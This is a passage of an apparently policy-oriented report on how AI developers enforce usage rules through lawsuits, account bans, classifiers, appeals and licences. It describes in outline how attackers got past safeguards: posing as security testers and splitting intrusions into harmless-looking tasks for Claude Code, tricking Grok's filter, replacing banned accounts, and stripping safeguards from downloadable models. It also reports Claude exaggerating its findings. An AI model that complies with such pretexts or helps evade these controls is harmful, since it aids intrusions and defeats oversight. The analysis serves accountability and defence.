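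### Obstacles to a contract claim

Microsoft's complaint spends several pages on its rules for AI use, including a ban on sexually explicit content, but makes no claim for breach of those rules, probably because the defendants had never agreed to them. A contract binds only the parties to it. Businesses accept Microsoft's customer agreement when they open an Azure account, but someone using a stolen key skips that step. The customers whose keys the defendants took had certainly accepted the agreement, so a claim under it would have been against those customers. Microsoft instead accused the defendants of interfering with its customer contracts.

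The same limit protects people who receive a model's output. If a user makes a fake nude picture and sends it to a friend, who posts it online, the friend has broken no promise to the developer.

Developers also have to identify the user, who may have signed up with a throwaway email address and a prepaid card. Microsoft could name four people only after two months of investigation and discovery, the process by which a party to a lawsuit can demand records from others. Identifying Harwood was easier for xAI because the police had arrested him five months before it sued.

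Proving loss may be the most basic difficulty. Contract damages compensate the person suing for their own losses from the breach. They don't normally punish anyone, and they don't cover harm to strangers, so they are poorly suited to misuse of AI. In the payroll example, the employee whose bank details the phisher steals could lose a month's wages, while the developer loses almost nothing and may have earned a subscription fee. xAI accuses Harwood of exposing victims to "profound and lasting harm" and of exposing xAI to legal risk and damage to its reputation. xAI can recover only its own losses, and it would be hard to work out how much one man added to them when millions of sexualised Grok images were already in the news.

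A company can try to fix the amount of damages in advance. X's terms of November 2024 set damages at $15,000 per million posts for people who collect posts on a very large scale without permission. Courts enforce such a figure if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is difficult to measure, but not if it is a penalty. A reasonable estimate for one phishing email would be hard to make.

Statutes can remove the need to prove loss, which helps to explain Microsoft's choice of claims. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act does this by allowing damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of breaking a digital lock. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 such acts, which would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It asks for the same range again for supplying the tools, and for triple damages under the racketeering law.

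An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, also spares the developer from having to calculate its loss. xAI can close Harwood's accounts without one, but if a judge bars him from Grok and he returns under another name, the judge can fine or jail him for contempt of court. That threat is serious for a person in South Carolina but matters much less to someone in Iran who has no plans to visit Virginia.

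A developer that wins money still has to collect it. None of the four people Microsoft named appears to live in the United States. An American judgment is practically unenforceable in Iran, and English courts generally refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against a person who was not in the foreign country and did not take part in the case. American courts can enforce a judgment against Harwood, but he may need his savings for his criminal defence. If the allegations are true, the people in the photographs may also have claims against him, and any money xAI collected would leave less for them.

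Developers can overcome all these obstacles when the user is a company with an address, a bank account and lawyers. In December 2022 the data company hiQ Labs accepted a $500,000 judgment in favour of LinkedIn, after a judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting members' profiles. Developers are most likely to win contract claims against such businesses, which are often competitors.

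### Copyright preemption

Even if the developer has identified a user who clearly agreed to the terms, that user may have a defence in copyright preemption. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to those it gives authors, such as the right to copy, adapt and distribute a work. Judges disagree about whether a promise not to copy something creates an equivalent right.

The leading case in favour of contracts is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had compiled a database from more than 3,000 telephone directories and sold it on CD-ROM under a licence that allowed consumers only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and began selling the listings online for less. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, which are plain facts, but enforced the licence anyway. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a copyright restricts everyone, whereas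 a contract restricts only the people who make it, so the licence would not bind a stranger who found the disc in the street.

A federal appeals court in New York reached the opposite conclusion in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). The website Genius publishes song lyrics, mostly without owning the copyright in them, and its terms forbade visitors from copying them for commercial use. Genius suspected Google of copying its transcriptions, so it marked them with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. The pattern appeared in Google's search results. The court still ruled against Genius, holding that its claim was in substance a complaint about copying, which only a copyright owner can bring. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

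*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) shows the weakness in Easterbrook's reasoning. A contract binds only the people who make it, but if hundreds of millions of people have to accept the same one, the effect is much like a right enforceable against everyone. Bright Data collects and sells public posts from X. X's users keep the copyright in their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, so X has no right of its own to stop others copying them. Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint, reasoning that X would otherwise be running a private copyright system that competes with the one Congress created.

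The common ban on using a model's outputs to train a competing model resembles X's rule in that it restricts the copying of text that the developer probably doesn't own. Henderson and Lemley point out that several developers disclaim ownership of the output, or even assign rights in it to users, but still forbid users to compete with them by using it. A developer that has given away its rights in the text has a weaker claim to it than X had to its users' posts.

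A ban on undressing real people in pictures protects the person shown, regardless of who owns the copyright in the finished picture or whether anybody copies it. The rule resembles privacy law, which Congress has largely left to the states. The ban on phishing concerns deceit rather than copying. A judge who agreed with the ruling against Genius could still find that a claim for breaking either rule is more than a claim about copying. Enforcing a ban on learning from uncopyrighted text arguably frustrates the purposes of copyright law, but it would be odd to argue the same about a phishing ban.

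Bans on harmful use could still fail in court. Henderson and Lemley write only that bans on competition "likely fare even worse", and the outcome may depend largely on how a ban is worded. For example, if a developer forbids users to publish machine-written articles without a label, a court could read the rule as a condition on distributing text, which is close to what copyright covers.

Where a developer sues also matters. The federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in Texas held in *Taquino v. Teledyne Monarch Rubber* (1990) that a broken promise is enough to distinguish a contract claim from a copyright claim, which favours xAI against Harwood. Preemption can also help AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) describes how OpenAI used it to defeat a publisher's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself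 by training on the publisher's articles.

### Breaking the rules and breaking in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and in some cases lets victims sue. If breaking a usage policy counted as either, a volunteer who broke OpenAI's policy by asking its chatbot for a campaign leaflet could be committing a federal crime. American courts have mostly refused to read the act that way.

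*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a number plate in a police database. He used his own login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It reasoned that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are closed to him, and the sergeant had access to the database even though he used it for an improper purpose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the test as whether the gates are "up or down". She warned that under the government's reading of the act, an employee who read the news on a work computer could be a criminal.

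The Ninth Circuit applied this test to hiQ's dispute with LinkedIn in April 2022, some months before hiQ lost on the contract claim. hiQ had collected profiles that anyone could view without a password. The judges concluded at a preliminary stage that this was probably not access without authorisation, because a public web page has no gate restricting access, even though LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop.

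A phisher who pays for a chatbot is like the police sergeant in Van Buren v. United States, because he misuses a system he is allowed to access. But someone with a stolen Azure key is using another person's credentials to enter a system he isn't allowed to access, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers that whatever he does next. Microsoft is suing three people who, as far as Microsoft could tell, never used their access to make anything that its terms forbid.

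| What the person does | Does it break the usage policy? | Is it a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a phishing email from his own account | Yes | No, though the fraud is a crime under other laws |
| Tricks the model into making a picture that its filter should block | Yes | Probably not, but the law is unsettled |
| Returns under a false name after the developer has told him he is banned | Usually | Possibly |
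| Makes harmless pictures with a stolen key | Not because of the pictures | Yes |

xAI alleges that Harwood logged in to his own accounts and used misleading prompts to get past Grok's filter, which is conduct that is hard to classify. A filter is a barrier of sorts, but it blocks a particular picture rather than closing off part of the computer, as a password does. The Supreme Court also left open whether a limit that exists only in a contract or policy can ever count as a closed gate.

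Microsoft has another argument for filters, under the law on digital locks. Because that law protects access to copyrighted works, Microsoft describes its filtering software as a creative work that reflects "nuanced artistic and safety considerations". A court may not accept this, but a filter is at least more like a lock than a written rule is. In the case that Bloomberg Law describes, the publisher had put instructions on its websites for automated programs not to collect its articles. The judge ruled that the publisher had not shown that these instructions were a technological measure for controlling access.

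The law on banned users is more favourable to developers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But Power Ventures did violate the act by continuing to access the site after Facebook sent it a letter revoking permission and blocked its internet address. A developer therefore has a better case against a user who returns after it has closed his account and clearly told him not to come back. The later rulings in *Van Buren* and hiQ's case make this less certain, though using a chatbot account, unlike viewing a public profile, usually requires a login.

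### What the lawsuits prevented

When xAI sued Harwood, the conduct it complains of had ended five months earlier and he was facing criminal charges. Making sexual images of real children can bring years in prison, and someone who accepts that risk seems unlikely to be deterred by having to pay damages to xAI.

The contract could add more to the law where the pictures show adults. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent or to threaten to do so, but not merely to make them. xAI's rules also cover making such pictures without sharing them, and the complaint accuses Harwood of creating sexual images of adults. But xAI can enforce that rule without suing, by refusing the request or closing the account. By its own count, it suspended tens of thousands of accounts in the first half of 2026, and this is the only suit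 it is known to have brought over what a user made.

Microsoft's suit had a more concrete result, the seizure of a website that the group would have needed to resume. The suit did not end the theft it describes. According to Microsoft, the group used the stolen keys from at least July to September 2024 and would have continued if Microsoft had not cancelled and replaced them, which it did three months before suing. Microsoft sued because it expected the group to start again once it found more keys.

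Prosecutors can seize websites too, but they have other cases to deal with, and this one involved suspects in at least four countries. Microsoft got its order in about three weeks. It also learned names it could pass to the police. Microsoft reports that an earlier seizure, of infrastructure run by a group in Vietnam that sold fake Microsoft accounts, reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 per cent. It gives no comparable figure for Storm-2139. According to the complaint, members of Storm-2139 had also adapted their tools to other companies' AI services, including Google's, so some of the group's customers may have moved to those services.

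The usage policy contributed little to that result. Microsoft's claims rest mainly on stolen API keys, bypassed technical protections and fraud, and it could have brought nearly all of them even if its AI rules had never mentioned sexual images.

A developer can often do more by helping the police than by suing the user, because it may hold the best evidence. Techdirt quotes a separate lawsuit in which a woman accuses xAI of failing to help the police. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11. According to the suit, xAI reported the matter but submitted only the original photograph, and it did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and information on his internet address. She contends that this material would have helped investigators identify him quickly.

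## Account bans at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers rarely sue their users, but they close millions of accounts, and they can usually do so even if the user never agreed to their terms. A ban prevents more misuse if it comes early and the banned person can't regain access.

### From a flag to a ban

Both companies first use software to look for violations, because no staff could read every conversation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to recognise one type of violation. Several can monitor a conversation at once while the user chats with the main model. Anthropic also uses hash matching, which reduces an uploaded picture to a short code and compares it with the codes of known child abuse images. OpenAI uses classifiers and hash matching too, along with blocklists and reasoning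 models, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

At OpenAI, trained staff then look at the flagged conversation in context, including what came before it and how the user has behaved over time. They can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer review or decide that the user broke a rule. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI closes the account, may close the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones.

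Anthropic seems to leave more of this to software. According to its undated statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, violations that pass certain thresholds trigger automatic action, while staff audit the system and decide borderline cases. The number of bans also suggests a reliance on software. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would require more than 650 reviewers working eight hours a day, weekends included.

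Some users get a warning or a suspension before a ban. Anthropic's stated grounds for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its other terms and opening an account from an unsupported country. Users banned by Anthropic can still log in to fill out an appeal form, export their data or delete their account. OpenAI also accepts appeals.

Notifying the police is a separate decision with a higher threshold than banning an account. OpenAI investigates a small share of cases in more depth, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones. It notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but did not disclose their outcomes.

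### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic has published worldwide totals for four half-years. The newest are from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the older ones are from its *Platform Security* (2025) and earlier editions of the current page. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
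| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously, but it doesn't explain the change on the page.

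The 42,000 reversals come to about 0.4 per cent of the bans in that period. The true number of wrongful bans could be well above 42,000, because only about 3.5 per cent of bans led to an appeal. People who lose a free account may not bother with a form, particularly if they can open another in a few minutes. Reviewers may also have upheld some bans wrongly.

The bigger gap is that Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason. A person who asked for ransomware and a person who signed up from an unsupported country each count as one ban. Each account in a network that opens thousands automatically also counts as one, and such networks could explain much of the rise in 2026. Cyber misuse may be only a small share of the total. Anthropic based a study of hackers on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure may not include all the hackers it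 caught, but it banned more than two million accounts in 2025 alone.

The totals also do not show how long the misuse had gone on or how many banned users came back. So 11.4 million bans could mean that Anthropic stopped a great deal of misuse or that it kept closing accounts belonging to the same few networks.

OpenAI publishes less about bans, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives no worldwide total for bans, appeals or reversals. It does report 126,597 tips to the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the same period, of which 12,614 came from hash matching, which finds pictures already in a database. These are much easier to recognise than new ones. Anthropic's classifier for new material led to 2,018 reports.

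OpenAI has to publish more detail for the European Union, but those figures are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and counts each action separately, so removing a picture and closing the user's account count as two actions.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations and 1 in 10,000 breaks a serious rule, which makes 10,000 violations. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of them flags 9,500 and misses 500. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 99,990,000 conversations, it produces 99,990 false flags, and only about 9 per cent of all its flags are correct.

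This invented classifier is ten times less likely to flag an honest conversation than the one in the earlier phishing example, but its flags are no more reliable because the violations are also ten times rarer. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 1 honest conversation in 10,500. As a rule of thumb, false flags have to be about as rare as violations for even half of all flags to be right.

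A developer can set the classifier to flag less readily, but it then misses more violations. If this cut the false-flag rate to 0.01 per cent and the share of violations caught to 80 per cent, the classifier would raise 8,000 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Honest users would be much better off, but the classifier would miss 2,000 violations instead of 500.

Human review helps more. If a reviewer judges 95 per cent of cases correctly, whether or not the user broke the rule, and the developer bans only when the reviewer agrees with the classifier, review would prevent 95 per cent of the classifier's wrongful bans but also spare 5 per cent of the rule-breakers it correctly flagged. The developer could also require a second reviewer to agree.

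| Who has to agree | Real violations | Honest conversations | Share that are real violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 9,500 | 99,990 | 9% |
| Classifier and one reviewer | 9,025 | 5,000 | 64% |
| Classifier and two reviewers | 8,574 | 250 | 97% |

The first round of review would take about 9,100 hours at five minutes per conversation, and more than a third of the bans would still be wrong. The second round would take far less time, because only 14,000 conversations are left, and it would remove nearly all the remaining mistakes. But this assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If a novelist has pasted in a convincing murder plot without mentioning the novel, both reviewers may well mistake it for a real plan.

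Waiting for repeated flags works in a similar way. An honest user who has 100 conversations with this service has nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one false flag, but less than a 0.5 per cent chance of two. A developer that acts only on the second flag therefore spares most honest users, as long as false flags are random. In practice they probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime writers, emergency nurses and security testers.

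### A hacking campaign under cover of security testing

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

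The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. This is the payroll email problem on a larger scale, since an honest tester would have sent many of the same requests. The group's sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, eventually exposed it.

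Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran before the first ban. By then the group had broken into several networks and searched stolen data for anything valuable. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

When the bans ended the group's access to Claude, the group had not yet breached all its targets. The bans may therefore have prevented some intrusions, but Anthropic can't say how many of the remaining attacks would have succeeded. Claude had also been unreliable, exaggerating its findings and sometimes reporting passwords that did not work.

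The bans came too late for organisations the hackers had already breached. Anthropic found signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams, who could keep using it without Claude. Anthropic's warnings probably helped the victims more than the bans did, because a victim that knows about an intrusion can change its passwords and shut the hackers out.

Anthropic does not report whether this group returned, but the group's methods have spread. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, now works in a similar way, and that free software reproduces much of the set-up. The report also gives a rare figure for how long misuse can last. A criminal stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

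### Networks that replace banned accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of secretly copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers to do it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

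These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and it used them to argue for US limits on chip exports to China. But it describes its evidence, including shared payment methods, matching internet addresses and technical data that it says it traced to particular employees.

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the three developers allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," Anthropic writes. The average account in the three campaigns handled fewer than 700 exchanges, so banning one did little to disrupt them.

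A single request in these campaigns could look ordinary, for example an instruction to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic recognised the copying because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time would miss this pattern. It would also have missed the dating apps that Anthropic describes in September, in which Claude played about 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real people over two weeks in April. Each chat read like ordinary role-play, and Claude could not see from inside a chat that the apps were fraudulently advertised as fully human.

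Anthropic gives no start dates for the February campaigns either. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

If Anthropic's attribution is right, all three developers returned. Anthropic counted another 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July 2026. It counted 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total it reported for DeepSeek in February, though some of that increase may reflect better detection. According to Anthropic, MiniMax had set up its own reselling business behind a shell company.

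A fourth company, Alibaba, ran the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges in three months. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic says the copied material helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The bans may have made copying slower and more expensive, but they did not prevent it.

A technical control did better in one case. The developer Zhipu tried to copy the hacking capabilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

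Anthropic has since tried to make banned accounts harder to replace. It now looks for the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts and bans those accounts together. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity. This should make each new account more expensive, but the resellers already use stolen cards and false identities, so these measures may not stop them for long.

OpenAI has the same problem with banned users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports "recidivism" by a propaganda operation that was probably Russian. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI added in February 2026 that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. A ban takes away one of their tools, but they may already have a substitute.

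### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at the local school. The attacker also died. DW reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described the decision in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policy but did not contact the police, because it found no "credible and imminent planning".

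The misuse seems to have lasted only a short time before the ban. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the chats described gun violence over several days. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, add that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times that month. Detection therefore worked fairly well compared with the other two cases.

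The ban did not keep the attacker out. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public, even though the company had a system for spotting banned users who return. O'Leary does not say when the attacker opened the second account or what it was used for. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that an American journalist found ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards.

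There is no sign that the ban prevented any harm. The user could open another account and did not need a chatbot to carry out a shooting. The decision about whether to alert the police might have made a difference.

Accounts of who made that decision differ. Fortune (2026), again drawing on the Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and eventually decided against it, which would mean the reviewers themselves did not think the case met the threshold. The government of British Columbia, which sued in California in September, alleges that the reviewers recommended a referral and OpenAI's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

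The province argues that "one telephone call" to the RCMP, Canada's federal police, "could have prevented the tragedy." That is possible, since the police would have had eight months to act, but it depends on what they could lawfully have done about someone who, by OpenAI's account, had no imminent plan.

No court had tested the province's allegations when it sued. Victims and their families have also sued, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims in total. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the shooting happened. OpenAI is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

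OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. By then the company had relaxed its test for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI considers the risk imminent. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would report the June 2025 account. Some of the changes began before the shooting. After it, OpenAI also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

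OpenAI announced more changes on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this keeps happening. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. OpenAI can use these measures at earlier warning signs than it would a ban, and a mistake does the user less harm.

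The effect of the new referral test is hard to judge. OpenAI gave no earlier figure to compare with its 200 referrals, and it has not said how many involved people who turned out to be dangerous. Its first report on the subject is due in early 2027.

### The costs of stricter enforcement

If the company responded to a case like Tumbler Ridge by flagging more conversations and calling the police sooner, nearly all the additional flags would be for harmless people, because people who will commit a mass shooting are far rarer than the 1 in 10,000 in the invented example. A mistaken referral can also do much more harm than a mistaken ban, since it may bring armed police to the home of a teenager who was writing a horror story.

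A wrongly banned user who built a small business on Claude may lose income while waiting for an answer to an appeal. No AI Lockout, a campaign for users who have lost accounts, complains that all they get is "a form and silence", and wants every appeal to receive a real review and a real reason. Anthropic's own count of 42,000 reversals shows that the problem isn't trivial, though the campaign's website is not neutral evidence of how common it is.

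Explaining a ban would help honest users correct a misunderstanding, but it would also help resellers learn which behaviour got their accounts closed, which gives companies a reason to stay vague. Companies could still explain more to users with a long record of ordinary use, who have more to lose and are less likely to be running a network of accounts.

Human review reduces wrongful bans but gives users less privacy. In the invented example, reviewers would have to read almost 100,000 honest conversations to find 9,500 bad ones. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI sends conversations to human reviewers when its system detects a plan to harm others. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, but a person who confides a violent fantasy to ChatGPT may not expect a stranger to read it. If he learns that one might, he could stop talking about it, and ChatGPT could no longer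 direct him to help.

Identity checks have a similar drawback. Anthropic found in its September investigation that scientists had used Claude for research on toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons. Its biology classifier mostly let this work through, by design, because a scientist's intent can't be determined from the text. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biology abilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting would protect legitimate researchers from mistaken blocks only if they are willing and able to prove who they are.

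### A safe harbour for researchers

Safety researchers have a particular reason to fear bans, because they test a model by trying to make it break the rules. A researcher who sends 500 requests for phishing emails to measure how many the model answers looks very much like a phisher. If the company closes his account halfway through, he can't finish the experiment. He may also study a different company's model next time, or leave out the findings most likely to annoy the developer.

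Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed a two-part remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who study its models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. Under the technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension, since a promise not to sue is of limited use to people who have lost access to the model.

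Longpre and colleagues thought developers' own access programmes were insufficient because a company can favour friendly researchers or reject a project that might embarrass it. They suggested that developers let trusted outsiders, such as universities, vouch for researchers, or at least offer a fair and transparent appeal after a suspension.

The hacking campaign of 2025 is a good argument for checking who qualifies for a safe harbour. The hackers got Claude's help by claiming to be security testers, so a safe harbour open to anyone who makes that claim would cover them too. Anthropic also lists security research programmes among the routes that fraudsters most often exploit to open accounts. Having universities vouch for researchers would reduce this risk but might exclude independent researchers. Some of them could qualify on appeal by showing a research plan written before the ban and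 a record of reporting flaws responsibly.

A safe harbour can be limited to some of what a researcher might do. It could protect someone who gets a model to write a phishing email and reports it, but not if they send the email to real employees. Generating and reporting the email harms nobody, and it may help the developer fix the filter.

### What developers have to disclose

Researchers who can't test a company's enforcement have to rely on what it publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 40. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

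As part of the earlier progress, several companies explained for the first time in 2024 how they enforce their usage policies, after the researchers asked each for a report. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that how people use the models, and with what effect, was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. This makes bans hard to judge, because nobody can tell what share of misuse a company catches without knowing how much there is. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about subjects such as usage policies.

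The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by describing a poor enforcement system in full. Many of the index's questions also changed in 2025, which may explain part of the fall in the average score.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to include their usage policies in technical documentation, which they must keep and give to the EU's AI Office on request. For usage policies, the standard form that accompanies the code of practice requires a link to the policy, a copy of it, or a statement that there is none, so a developer could complete that item truthfully without ever having banned anyone.

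Developers of the most capable models must also record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The regulator might then learn of a grave case of misuse, but it would not learn how a developer handles the millions of smaller ones.

The Digital Services Act, an older EU law, requires companies to disclose much more about enforcement. They must count their actions by type of violation, detection method and penalty, and estimate how often their automated systems make mistakes. Anthropic's worldwide totals omit many of these details. But the law was written for services that host or spread other people's content, and Anthropic maintains that it covers only some features of Claude. The figures reported under the law may therefore leave out a private conversation in which someone asks for ransomware.

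## Llama and Stable Diffusion: use restrictions on downloadable models

Account bans don't work on models that people can download, such as Meta's Llama language models and Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion. Once someone runs the model on their own computer, the developer can't see the requests or cut off access.

Developers can still build in safeguards before release. Stability AI told a US government agency in 2024 that it filters unsafe material out of its training data and trains its models to behave more safely. But users can undo much of this work. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting 3 per cent of a model's weights removed its safeguards. Users can also teach a model what the developer left out by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). Some researchers are trying to build models that resist harmful retraining, but so far they have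 only made such retraining more expensive.

The developer also cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it. When X stopped @grok from putting real people in bikinis, the block applied to everyone who used @grok. But if Stability AI releases a safer version of Stable Diffusion, people can keep using the old one.

Developers of downloadable models rely on the licence to restrict use. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 under an OpenRAIL (Open & Responsible AI License) licence. It lets people copy and adapt the model, as an ordinary open-source licence does, but it also lists forbidden uses, and anyone who passes the model on is supposed to pass on the list. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, which includes an acceptable use policy.

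### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's policy forbids using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Six Chinese researchers nevertheless used it to build ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool, as Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's main research body, the Academy of Military Science. They fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue and hoped to use ChatBIT later for strategic planning and command decisions.

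Other researchers in China's defence industry had similar projects. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes how researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In a simulation, this raised their score for jamming strategy by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at an institute of the arms maker Norinco were exploring Llama 2 for simulated battles.

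None of this shows that Llama made the Chinese army much stronger. ChatBIT outperformed another Llama-based model in its developers' tests, but they did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning starts from an already trained model and normally needs far less data.

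The case is better evidence about the licence. Cheung calls restrictions like Meta's "paper tigers", and the researchers named Llama in papers published under their own names, so they either did not know about the ban or were not deterred by it.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes a statement in which the company also called the alleged role of one outdated Llama model "irrelevant", saying that China was investing more than $1 trillion in the technology race and that Chinese companies were releasing open models of their own. If Meta was right, the ban would have achieved little even if the researchers had obeyed it.

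It is also unclear which Llama the ChatBIT team used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, which is when Meta introduced the original Llama. Meta offered the original only for research and non-commercial use, but unofficial copies soon spread. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta sent takedown requests for some of these copies, then gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests. If the ChatBIT team worked from an unofficial copy, they may never have seen Meta's terms.

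### Meta's exception for the United States and its allies

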